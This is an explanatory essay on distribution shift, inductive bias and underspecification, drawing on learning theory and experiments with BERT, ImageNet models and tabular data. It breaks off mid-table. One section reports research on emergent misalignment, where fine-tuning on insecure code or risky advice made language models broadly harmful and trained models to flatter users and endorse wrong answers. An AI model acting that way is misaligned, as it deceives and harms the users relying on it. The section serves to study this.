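# Do causal assumptions and other data-efficient methods make models more robust to distribution shift than more training data?

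## What does it mean to learn by searching for functions that fit the data?

In supervised learning, an algorithm receives example inputs with their correct answers, called labels, and returns a function that assigns labels to new inputs. The inputs might be patient records and the labels diagnoses. The function usually works well on new inputs of the same sort as the training examples, but often works worse on others. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) mentions a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, whose accuracy depended on socio-economic conditions in Thai clinics. This problem is called distribution shift, because people use the model on data from a different distribution than the training data.

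Developers can collect more data or build in prior assumptions about the problem, such as which inputs cause the label. Such assumptions have long been thought to reduce the amount of data a model needs, and many researchers hope they also make it more robust to distribution shift. Whether they do this better than extra data is largely a question for experiments, but part of the answer can be found by counting.

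### The search

*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) describes the standard setup. Each example pairs an input x with a label y and comes from an unknown distribution p(x, y). The training data are m examples drawn independently from the same p, or "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed). The algorithm picks a function f from a model class, the set of functions it can return, such as all straight-line boundaries in a plane or everything a certain neural network can compute under some setting of its weights. A loss function scores each mistake, and the goal is to minimise the risk R(f), the average loss of f over p.

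Nobody can compute the risk, because p is unknown. Ordinary training amounts to empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which instead looks for the function in the class with the smallest average loss on the training examples. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the chosen function's accuracy on new examples from p, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is its accuracy on examples from some other distribution.

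A good fit is weak evidence if the class is large. Leibniz pointed out that some equation will pass through any set of ink spots, however randomly they fell on the paper. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen tell the story to introduce a result of learning theory: over too large a class, ERM can fail to approach the lowest achievable risk even with unlimited data, so someone has to restrict the class. For a finite class the trade is short enough to write down. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, restates a standard bound which, for N functions on an equal footing and a loss between 0 and 1, takes this form with probability at least 1 − δ:

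R(f) ≤ (average training loss of f) + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

With 256 functions, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.065, so a function that fits the training data perfectly has an error rate of at most 6.5% on new data from the same source. With only 8 functions in the class, roughly 600 examples give the same guarantee. The smaller class is more data-efficient, meaning it needs fewer training examples to reach a given ID accuracy, because it has fewer wrong functions for the data to eliminate.

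The guarantee holds only for p. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen write that "all bets are off" once the i.i.d. assumption fails. Their example is a vision system that recognises cows reliably but misses a cow on a beach, because cows rarely appeared on beaches in the training pictures.

### Kinds of shift

We can write p(x, y) as p(x) · p(y|x), the distribution of inputs times the distribution of labels given the input, or as p(y) · p(x|y). The usual names for distribution shifts depend on which factor changes.

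- **Covariate shift** is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays put. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the case of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then has to work at night.
- **Label shift** is a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays put. In an example from *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025), prevention makes an infection rarer, but the patients who do have it present as they always did.
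- **Concept shift** is a change in p(y|x) itself. D2L's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, part of an online textbook, offers the names of soft drinks, which vary from region to region of the United States.

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) observes that no method can be robust to concept shift if the relation between inputs and labels may change in any way. Every claim of robustness therefore assumes that something stays fixed between training and use, and is only as well supported as that assumption.

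### No free lunch

Even if p(y|x) doesn't change, the training data alone provide no information about the labels of unseen inputs. This is the core of the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a version by counting. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and the training data include the labels of m inputs. Then k^(n−m) functions fit the data, and for each unseen input, the same number of these functions give each label.

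Their illustration uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18 as both inputs and outputs, with arithmetic modulo 19. The data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Most people guess f(x) = x, which gives 0 at input 0. But f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) also fits all three points, and it gives 9 at input 0. In total, about 288 quintillion functions fit the data. Since they all fit equally well, the preference for f(x) = x comes from the person guessing.

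Here, "leftover functions" means the functions in the model class that fit the training data equally well. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one of them to another, and it may be deliberate or a by-product of how training works. Wilson distinguishes restrictions, which remove functions from the class, from soft biases, which keep every function available but favour some of them. One example of a soft bias is a high-degree polynomial with a heavier penalty on its higher powers, which gives a straight line unless the data can only be fitted well by a curve.

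Wolpert read the no-free-lunch theorem as showing that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object that this average gives equal weight to all possible labellings, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They keep the weaker claim that for any algorithm that takes only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. They add that ERM is not such an algorithm, because it takes a model class as well as data. On this view, bias is a normal part of learning that the user has to justify case by case.

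Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) go further in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. They argue that one bias, a preference for simple functions, should let a flexible learner do well on many unrelated problems, because real data are highly compressible and random labellings almost never are. As evidence, they reshaped tables of data on clicks and airline delays into images and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks still generalised, although the tables had no spatial structure to exploit. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that such biases work but deny that past success can ultimately justify them, because learning from past problems which bias to use is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it.

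Goldblum and colleagues note in passing a distinction that is more important for robustness. The existence of problems on which a learner fails is different from a trained model's failure on out-of-distribution inputs. A preference for simple functions may work very well in general and still not determine which of two equally simple functions to choose when both fit the training data.

### Three inputs and 256 functions

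A small version of the cow problem shows this. The learner uses three yes-or-no inputs to decide whether a picture shows a cow. Let x1 be 1 if the animal has the shape of a cow, x2 1 if the background is grass, and x3 1 if the light is bright. The correct label always equals x1. In the training pictures, every cow stands on grass and no other animal does, so x2 always equals x1 there.

Three binary inputs make eight possible pictures. A function labels each picture 0 or 1, so there are 2^8 = 256 functions. Only four pictures occur in training. Written as x1x2x3, they are 000, 001, 110 and 111, with labels 0, 0, 1 and 1. A function that fits must match those four labels but can assign either label to each of the other four pictures (010, 011, 100, 101), which leaves 2^4 = 16 functions. If the four training pictures are equally common, the learner needs eight or nine draws on average to see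 them all. Further draws only repeat these pictures, so 16 functions would still fit after a million more.

All 16 functions have perfect ID accuracy, but they differ on the four missing pictures, where shape and background disagree. One function, "the label is x1", gets all four right. Four functions get three right, six get two, four get one, and the grass detector, "the label is x2", gets none.

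Now suppose we assume that the label depends on at most one input. Only eight functions satisfy this (two constants, the three inputs and their three negations), and only two of them fit the data, x1 and x2. The assumption rules out the other 14 functions that fit the data but keeps the best and the worst. A learner that picks between the two at random is still right, on average, on half of the missing pictures.

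Suppose instead that x2 is irrelevant. That leaves 16 possible functions of x1 and x3 before training. The training pictures happen to contain all four combinations of x1 and x3, so only the correct function fits them.

Adding one labelled picture of a cow on a beach in bright light (101, label 1) also reduces the number of functions that fit the data from 16 to 8. If the learner assumes that only one input matters, the same picture reduces the number from two to one.

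| Assumption | Functions before any data | Left after the training data | Left after one cow on a beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 16 | 8 |
| Label depends on at most one input | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| x2 is irrelevant | 16 | 1 | 1 |

Data and assumptions both remove functions, so an assumption can reduce the amount of data needed. The learner needs all four missing pictures to be sure of x1 if it makes no assumption, but any one of them is enough under the one-input assumption.

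The example also shows that data efficiency and robustness, which are easily confused, are different properties. Under the one-input assumption, two well-chosen training pictures (000 and 110) are enough for perfect ID accuracy, whereas an unrestricted learner needs four. But this assumption doesn't rule out the grass detector. Assuming that x2 is irrelevant does rule it out, but the learner still needs all four pictures. A method can be both data-efficient and robust, but each property has to be argued for separately.

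The belief that grass does not make an animal a cow would presumably justify ignoring x2. Background is a spurious feature here, an input that predicts the label in training through a relation that may not hold elsewhere. Causal assumptions are a way to state such beliefs exactly, usually in a structural causal model, a set of equations for how direct causes and noise produce each variable. The belief has to come from outside the training set. Someone who wrongly declared x1 irrelevant could still fit every training picture using x2 alone.

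Classifying the shift doesn't help to choose between the functions either, because the kind of shift a model faces depends partly on which inputs it uses. Suppose cows start to appear on beaches. If we consider all three inputs, this is covariate shift, because the pictures are new but the label still equals x1. For a model that uses only x2, it is concept shift, because grass no longer indicates a cow.

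In real problems, labels contain errors, a neural network can represent far too many functions that fit the data to list them all, and new samples from the same source keep adding information for a long time before they become redundant. The ambiguity between x1 and x2 remains despite these differences, and experiments have found trained networks that make similar predictions on familiar data but different ones on unfamiliar data.

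### Three things people mean by "more data"

More samples from the same distribution are the easiest data to collect, and they are the kind the bound above applies to. They improve ID accuracy, but in the cow example they rule out no more functions once all four training pictures have appeared.

More varied samples include inputs that the original source did not supply, such as the cow on the beach. But the variety has to separate the right features, in this case cows and grass. Pictures taken at dusk, in fog or from farther away would make the collection look more varied, but the grass detector would still fit the data if every cow in them stood on grass.

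Samples from the target distribution, the data on which people will use the model, are the most direct remedy for distribution shift. Many correction methods assume these samples are available, a criticism that *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) makes of methods that adapt a medical model to the place where doctors will use it. Before deployment, developers often have no such samples, or only unlabelled ones. From unlabelled pictures of cows on beaches, a developer could learn that shape and background are no longer paired as they were in training, but the pictures alone would not eliminate any of the 16 functions.

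A claim that "more data" does or does not make models more robust can therefore be true in one sense and false in another, which explains some of the disagreement between the two main camps.

### Structure or scale

Advocates of causal learning treat the cow on the beach as the typical case. Schölkopf and colleagues relay the argument that generalising well outside the i.i.d. setting requires an underlying causal model, since statistical associations hold only while conditions stay the same. They also expect a causal model to need less data to adapt. If its parts correspond to separate mechanisms in the world, a new environment should disturb only a few of them, and the learner should need few examples to correct those.

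Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, write more bluntly that for causality "scale is not enough". Students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades, but no number of such records can show whether a struggling student should work less, because aptitude may affect both study time and grades. The proofs they cite concern questions like this one, about what would happen if someone intervened. Predicting a label after a distribution shift can be easier, so the proofs do not settle whether scale is enough for robustness. The remedies they name are expert knowledge or a different kind of data, for example from interventions, so the right data can help answer even causal questions.

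*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay on seventy years of AI research, is the best-known statement of the opposing position. Sutton argues that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built their own understanding of the problem into their systems, which helped in the short term, but that general methods using more computation later did better. Ebtekar and colleagues note that in vision, convolutional networks, which are designed to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image, have since largely given way to methods with even less built-in structure. Wilson cites a 2023 result by Gruver and colleagues in which transformers, one such method, learned to treat patterns this way even more consistently than convolutional networks can.

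Sutton writes about performance in general and never mentions distribution shift. Extending his argument to robustness requires assuming that a broad enough collection of training data will already contain cows on beaches, so that training eliminates the grass detector without anyone having thought about grass. This is plausible for cows, which people photograph everywhere, but less obviously so for a rare disease that only three hospitals treat. How often broad data include the examples that distinguish between the remaining functions that fit the data, and how often people know in advance which inputs to ignore, are empirical questions whose answers may well differ between fields.

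## Why do functions that fit the same data behave differently when the data change?

Training data constrain a function only on the inputs they contain, which is why 16 functions still fit the data in the three-input cow example. More than one function can fit even when the model class is exactly right and has only two numbers to estimate.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give the example of a standard epidemic model. It divides a population of N people into susceptible, infected and recovered. With S people susceptible and I infected, the number of infected people changes at the rate

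dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how long a person stays infectious. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine the difference β − 1/D but not β or D separately. Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.2 a day. This fits β = 0.3 with D = 10 days, and it also fits β = 0.7 with D = 2 days. In the first case about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second less than 5%.

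More accurate counts from the same early weeks would barely help. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted simulated data, the forecast depended on which value of D the search started from. Epidemiologists get around this by using outside information, such as clinical data on how long patients stay infectious.

### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure "underspecified" if it could return many functions with about the same ID accuracy. They distinguish this from a more familiar cause of failure, in which the most accurate function on the training distribution relies on a spurious feature. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink may have reflected information that the picture lacked, in which case a model that ignored it would have lost ID accuracy.

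In an underspecified problem, a function without the flaw would be just as accurate on the training distribution, and the training procedure doesn't distinguish between the two. Researchers can test for this by training the same model several times with different random seeds, which fix arbitrary choices such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. The copies should all fail in the same way if a conflict between ID accuracy and robustness explains the failure, but they may behave differently if the problem is underspecified.

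### Experiments with random seeds

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, ran this test on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They fine-tuned it 100 times, each time training the same pretrained model further on MNLI, a smaller dataset for judging whether one sentence implies another. Only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final layer varied between runs.

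All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI examples, and two models gave the same answer 93% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a test set designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts such as shared words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. On examples that swap the subject and object in this way, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, while guessing would give 50%. Across all the examples with misleading shared words, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%.

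However, the models all did badly on some sentence pairs. When the first sentence was passive ("The senators were helped by the managers") and the second reversed who helped whom, no model got more than 4% right. Seeds seem to matter when the learner has only a weak preference among the functions that fit the training data. When the preference is strong, every copy can make the same mistake, and retraining with a different seed won't reveal it.

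Juneja and colleagues (2022) later looked at where these 100 models lay in weight space. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the models misled by word overlap were in different regions of low loss from the models that coped with it.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar spreads in other fields. For images, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the ImageNet collection. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much larger collection. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets. ObjectNet shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

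| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (in-distribution) | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| ImageNet, heavily pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| ImageNet, altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

BiT did much better on every shifted test. This supports the advocates of scale, although BiT had more parameters as well as more data. Its copies still differed several times more on the shifted tests than on ImageNet.

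Their genetic example is closer to causal questions. Neighbouring genetic variants are often so strongly correlated that a model can use one in place of another. The researchers built 1,000 linear models to predict eye pressure, each using a different choice of variants from the same clusters. The models were about equally accurate on the mostly British population that the training data came from. Their accuracy varied far more on people outside that population, and a model's rank in one group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the other (a rank correlation of 0.135). A variant that is only near a causal one can predict well only while the two remain correlated, which they may not be in another population.

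Some of the variation between copies is noise from a limited test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates how much for BERT, using 1,000 fine-tuning runs at each of two sizes. For the smaller model, test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but only 0.21 points reflected real differences between runs. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Noise of this size couldn't produce a range from 0% to 66%, but small spreads, like ResNet-50's on ObjectNet, need a statistical check. D'Amour and colleagues found that the ObjectNet spread was larger than random errors would explain (p = 0.002).

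Newer experiments show the same problem. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 copies of a small transformer on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appeared only as codes, so the model had to infer the geography from the statements. Each copy then learned a new task, computing angles between lines that connect cities, from examples in which all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The median copy reached 89% accuracy on new examples of this kind. On examples that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the copies' pretraining losses were within a 5% band. Picking the copies with the lowest loss worked no better than picking at random, since only 2 of the 27 with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised well.

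Yang and Park traced the difference to the copies' internal representations of the cities. In a separate version of the experiment, giving the network each city's true coordinates raised accuracy on mixed examples from 17% to 90%, while shuffled coordinates had no effect. They also trained two poor copies to imitate a good one. The poor copies' accuracy rose to 28% and 27% when they were trained to match its internal activity, but stayed at about 7% when they were trained to match its outputs on the pretraining text. So models can give nearly the same answers on familiar text and still differ in what they will learn from the next dataset. The setting is artificial, but transferring representations also raised accuracy on two-step questions from 26% to 40% in Pythia-160M, a small real language model.

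### Parameter volume and simplicity

Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. This is a search over weights, and many settings of the weights can compute the same function. If one function that fits the data corresponds to a larger region of weight space than another, the search might find it more often for that reason alone.

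A single artificial neuron can illustrate this. It outputs "cow" if w₁ · shape + w₂ · grass > t, where shape and grass are each 0 or 1. Suppose we draw w₁ and w₂ at random between −1 and 1, and t between 0 and 1. We keep only the draws that output "cow" when both features are present and "no cow" when neither is. The middle column shows how often each remaining function occurs. In the last column, the grass input is 0 or 2 instead of 0 or 1, to represent a stronger signal from the background.

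| The neuron answers "cow" if it detects | Equal inputs | Grass input doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, whatever the background | 29% | 11% |
| Grass, whatever the shape | 29% | 56% |
| Either one | 29% | 28% |
| Only both together | 14% | 6% |

The doubling adds no information about cows, and all four functions still fit the training data. But a random search now finds the grass detector five times as often as the shape detector.

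In larger networks the volumes differ enormously, and simple functions seem to have larger ones. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) made this argument about the mapping from weights to functions. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) gives an intuition for functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. A complex function typically requires the weights to satisfy more conditions, and each extra condition shrinks the region of weights that computes it.

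It is less clear how much of a network's success comes from volume and how much from gradient descent itself. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) compared the two on small networks that classify handwritten digits or items of clothing. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1, which gave their basic network 2^75,958 possible settings. They used a sampling method from statistical physics to estimate the test accuracy of a typical setting that fits the training data.

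With 30 training digits, a typical network that fit the training data was 28.5% accurate on new digits, compared with 58.7% for one trained by gradient descent. With 600 digits, accuracy rose to 75.0% and 88.5%. Gradient descent seems to add a useful bias of its own, which matters most when data are scarce. The gap also narrowed in most of the other comparisons, although networks with only two possible weight values may not be representative of ordinary ones.

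These are all in-distribution accuracies. Pakman and colleagues point out that a preference for simple functions is a property of the learner, whereas whether a function "generalises well" depends on the test distribution. So the same preference could help on one distribution and harm on another.

### When the simplest function is the wrong one

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an experiment that clearly shows this preference. In one of its datasets, each image joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph. Either half is enough to identify the class, but the digit is much easier to learn.

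After training, the experimenters shuffled either the photographs or the digits between images and left the other half of each image unchanged. They measured performance by AUC, which is 1 for perfect separation of the classes and about 0.5 for guessing. Shuffling the photographs left the AUC at 1.00, but shuffling the digits lowered it to about 0.5, even though the photographs still identified every class. The networks had therefore learned nothing usable from the photographs. The result held for several types of network and training method.

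If the digit is a spurious feature and its relation to the label changes, such a network fails completely, and its perfect in-distribution accuracy doesn't predict this failure.

In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that early demonstrations of the bias used partly artificial data because simplicity is hard to define in general. They give a rigorous definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. In natural data, the spurious feature may also be harder to learn than the reliable one, and the bias would then help. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that the bias can do harm even without an obvious shortcut, because some groups in the data may be simpler for a model than others.

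### Narrow and broad solutions in language models

Fine-tuning a large language model raises the same problem. If a developer trains a model on examples of risky financial advice, the model could fit them by giving bad advice only about money or by becoming harmful in general. The examples are all about money, so they don't distinguish between the two. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called "emergent misalignment".

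Soligo and colleagues (2026) asked why models learn the broad solution. They compared the two solutions by efficiency, which is how low the training loss gets for a given amount of change to the weights, and stability, which is how little the loss rises when the weights are disturbed. Stability is closely related to parameter volume, since a solution that tolerates larger disturbances has a larger region of low loss around it in weight space. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found the broad solution much easier to reach.

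Zhang and colleagues looked for narrower solutions by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available model, on risky financial advice with different schedules for the size of the training steps. None of these schedules clearly reduced misalignment at a similar or lower training loss. In most of their experiments, models that fitted the narrow data more closely were more broadly misaligned.

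Models can still learn narrow solutions. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models, each under one of 15 system prompts (standing instructions that precede a user's message). They taught the models behaviours such as flattering the user or mentioning goblins, then checked whether the behaviours also appeared under other prompts. The more the training prompt moved the model's internal state away from its default, the more the behaviour stayed confined to that prompt (correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in two model families). Behaviours that would otherwise have spread also stayed narrow when training penalised the model for drifting from a reference version of itself.

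In one experiment, researchers first trained a model, using no flattery, to respond to ordinary web text under a "playful" prompt the same way it did by default. After they then trained it to flatter, the rate at which it endorsed users' wrong answers differed by 5.6 percentage points between the training prompt and other prompts. Without the first step, the difference was 26 points. The earlier training had changed which solution the model learned from the same data.

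The evidence on emergent misalignment is unsettled. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced it by narrow fine-tuning, but found that it depended on superficial properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect disappeared when the experimenters equalised the length of the responses. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as contested and cites evidence that the measured amount of misalignment changes substantially when different judges score the same answers. There is better evidence that two solutions fit the data than there is for any one explanation of why models usually learn the broad one.

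### Are good inductive biases enough?

One could object that learners must already have good inductive biases because they work so well. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) makes the general argument that a broad model class is often enough, provided that it contains a good rule and the learner tends to find simple rules. In the earlier example with 256 functions and 1,000 examples, even making the class a million times larger raises the guaranteed maximum error rate only from 6.5% to 10.6%.

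But the bound covers only in-distribution accuracy, and robustness also depends on which of the functions that fit the training data the learning algorithm tends to select. The BERT runs show that this tendency can be too weak to determine which function is selected, and the digit and photograph examples show that it can strongly favor a function that fails when the data change.

The objection is still partly right. BiT's higher scores suggest that pretraining on broad data can improve a model's biases, and even in McCoy and colleagues' experiment the best run got two thirds of the swapped sentences right. So ordinary training can produce functions that handle the shift better. D'Amour and colleagues also conclude that requiring better biases need not reduce ID accuracy. But developers can't tell from ID accuracy which function they have, so they need tests of the particular behaviour they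 want.

McCoy and colleagues suggest remedying this with models that have stronger inductive biases or with training sets that cover more linguistic phenomena. The second remedy requires more varied data, not just more examples like those in MNLI.

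## Does more data from the same source help under distribution shift?

A model may mislabel an input because its training sample was too small or because the training distribution doesn't determine the answer, as with the cow on a beach. Statisticians call the first kind of error "estimation error", and it shrinks as the sample grows. The second kind would remain even if the learner knew the training distribution exactly. Real models usually have both problems, so extra samples can improve accuracy after a shift and still leave much of the error.

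### A bound on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that separates these parts. They call the training distribution the source, S, and write T for the target distribution. For every function h in the model class,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of h on the source and the target. The best joint error, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single function in the class achieves. If λ is large, no function in the class does well on both distributions.

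Any two functions in the class have some probability of labeling a source input differently, and some probability of labeling a target input differently. The divergence d(S, T) is twice the largest gap between these two probabilities, over all pairs of functions.

To prove the bound, let h* be the function that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the target at most ½d(S, T) more often than on the source, and on the source they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

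Suppose the target in the cow example contains all eight pictures equally often. The shape detector makes no mistakes on either distribution, so λ = 0. The shape and grass detectors agree on every training picture but disagree on half of the target pictures, so ½d(S, T) = 0.5. A function that fits the training distribution perfectly can therefore have a target error of up to 50%, which is the grass detector's error.

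Extra labelled samples help the learner find a function with low source error. *Lecture 2*, a set of course slides (Tian, 2024), gives a related bound with a separate term for this effect. The term is proportional to √(V/n), where n is the number of source examples and V measures how flexible the model class is. Four times as much data halves this term, but the terms for the shift don't depend on n. Unlabelled examples from both distributions would improve the estimate of d(S, T) without reducing its true value.

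Restricting the model class can reduce the divergence d(S, T). If the class contains only functions that ignore the background, any two of them disagree equally often on the source and the target, so the divergence is zero and any function in the class that fits the source perfectly also fits the target perfectly. Assuming that only one input matters, without specifying which, leaves ½d(S, T) at 0.5 because both detectors stay in the class.

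### When both accuracies rise together

The bound covers the worst function in the class, but ordinary training may find a much better one. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many types and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. On most of the shifts they studied, the models lay close to a straight line once the axes were stretched near 0% and 100%. Among 1,060 models trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and tested on a later collection of the same kind, ID accuracy explained 99.7% of the variance in OOD accuracy on this scale.

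They also trained models on random subsets containing between 1% and 80% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Models trained on more data were more accurate on both test sets and stayed on the same line. More data from the same source therefore helped after the shift, but OOD accuracy remained lower than ID accuracy. At the same ID accuracy, models improved by extra data were about as accurate on the new photographs as models improved by a better architecture.

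*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) found a similar trend in tables of data such as medical records and survey answers. Across 15 tasks and 19 types of model, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.81. This figure pools all the tasks, so some of the correlation may arise because hard tasks are hard on both distributions.

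Miller and colleagues found exceptions. One was Camelyon17, in which a model must detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training data. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. This looks like underspecification, and a larger sample from the original hospitals might not reduce the range.

### When they move apart

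ID and OOD accuracy can also be negatively related. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, retrained only the last layer of ten networks already trained on Camelyon17, using different seeds and one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The pattern was clearer when they trained groups of models with a penalty for relying on the same features, which produced a wider range of solutions. They also found inverse correlations to some extent on four of five other datasets.

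Earlier studies missed this trade-off partly because of which models they compared. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models with ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trend disappeared. The points instead formed a vertical line, with similar ID accuracies and very different OOD accuracies, as in a large earlier study that had reported no trade-off.

They call the underlying problem "misspecification", meaning that the function with the highest ID accuracy is not the one that works best elsewhere, as with the skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Their experiments varied training time and random seeds rather than the amount of data, but extra data could also do harm under misspecification.

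Suppose both cow detectors sometimes make mistakes. In the training distribution, the shape detector is right on 90% of pictures and the grass detector on 95%, and their mistakes are independent. In the target distribution, the shape detector is still right on 90% of pictures, but the grass detector is right on only 5%. The learner chooses the detector that makes fewer mistakes on the training examples, and picks at random if they tie.

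| Training examples | Chance of choosing shape | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 93% | 35% |
| 100 | 9% | 95% | 12% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.01% | 95% | 5% |

With ten examples, the learner sometimes chooses the shape detector by luck. More data reduces the estimation error, so the learner almost always chooses the grass detector, which is better on the training distribution.

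### Noisy labels and irrelevant features

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes another way extra data can hurt. It requires some wrong training labels, many nuisance features (input features irrelevant to the task), and a model that fits every training label, including the wrong ones.

A model can't use the relevant features to fit a wrong label, so it has to memorise the label by giving weight to nuisance features. At a noise rate of 20%, 300 examples contain about 60 wrong labels and 3,000 contain about 600. Fitting more wrong labels spreads weight over more nuisance features. This may do little damage on the training distribution, where their contributions can largely cancel out. But if a shift moves many of these features in a direction that lowers the model's score, the small contributions add up and can reverse its decision.

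Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and answer "positive" if the total is above zero. Suppose the model uses k nuisance features, with weights between τ and M in size. Let γ be how far the shift moves these features against the weights on average, σ the spread of the shift, and C the highest score of any positive example. If C is at most kτγ, the shift turns a correct positive answer into a wrong one with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

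Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

For example, if every weight is 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 1, the formula gives no guarantee with 20 nuisance features. With 50, at least 89% of the correct positive answers become wrong, and with 100, more than 99.9% do.

In a simulation with one relevant feature and 299 irrelevant ones, larger training sets always raised in-distribution accuracy. They raised out-of-distribution accuracy when all the labels were correct but lowered it when some were wrong.

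The researchers then trained over 400 networks on satellite images, after making half of the labels noisy and linking the region of the world to the label. Among networks that fitted all the noisy labels, those with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean. It was also positive, but weaker, for networks that hadn't fitted all the noisy labels, for example because training stopped early.

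The direct evidence that extra data does harm comes from the simulation, because the satellite experiment compares different networks. A noise rate of 50% is also much higher than most developers would accept. Still, the two controls suggest that cleaning the labels or not fitting them perfectly would help.

### Training on up to ten million rows

*On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on real data. It varies the number of training examples in eight prediction tasks from 10,000 to around ten million, keeping each task's inputs and test set fixed. In seven tasks, the test data come from a later period than the training data. For flight delays, for example, the training data cover 2016 to 2022 and the test data cover 2024. In the eighth task, judging search results, the test queries come from a different distribution than the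 training queries. Each task also has an in-distribution (ID) test set of examples held out from the training period.

Every method was tuned separately at each size. The table shows out-of-distribution results for LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, and for an ordinary neural network. The first six tasks are scored by prediction error, so lower is better. The last two use average precision, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above the others, so higher is better.

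| Task | Trees, 10,000 examples | Trees, largest set | Network, 10,000 examples | Network, largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking time | 0.489 | 0.477 | 0.490 | 0.476 |
| Delivery time | 0.554 | 0.539 | 0.557 | 0.544 |
| Map routing | 0.167 | 0.159 | 0.168 | 0.159 |
| Weather | 1.621 | 1.413 | 1.665 | 1.443 |
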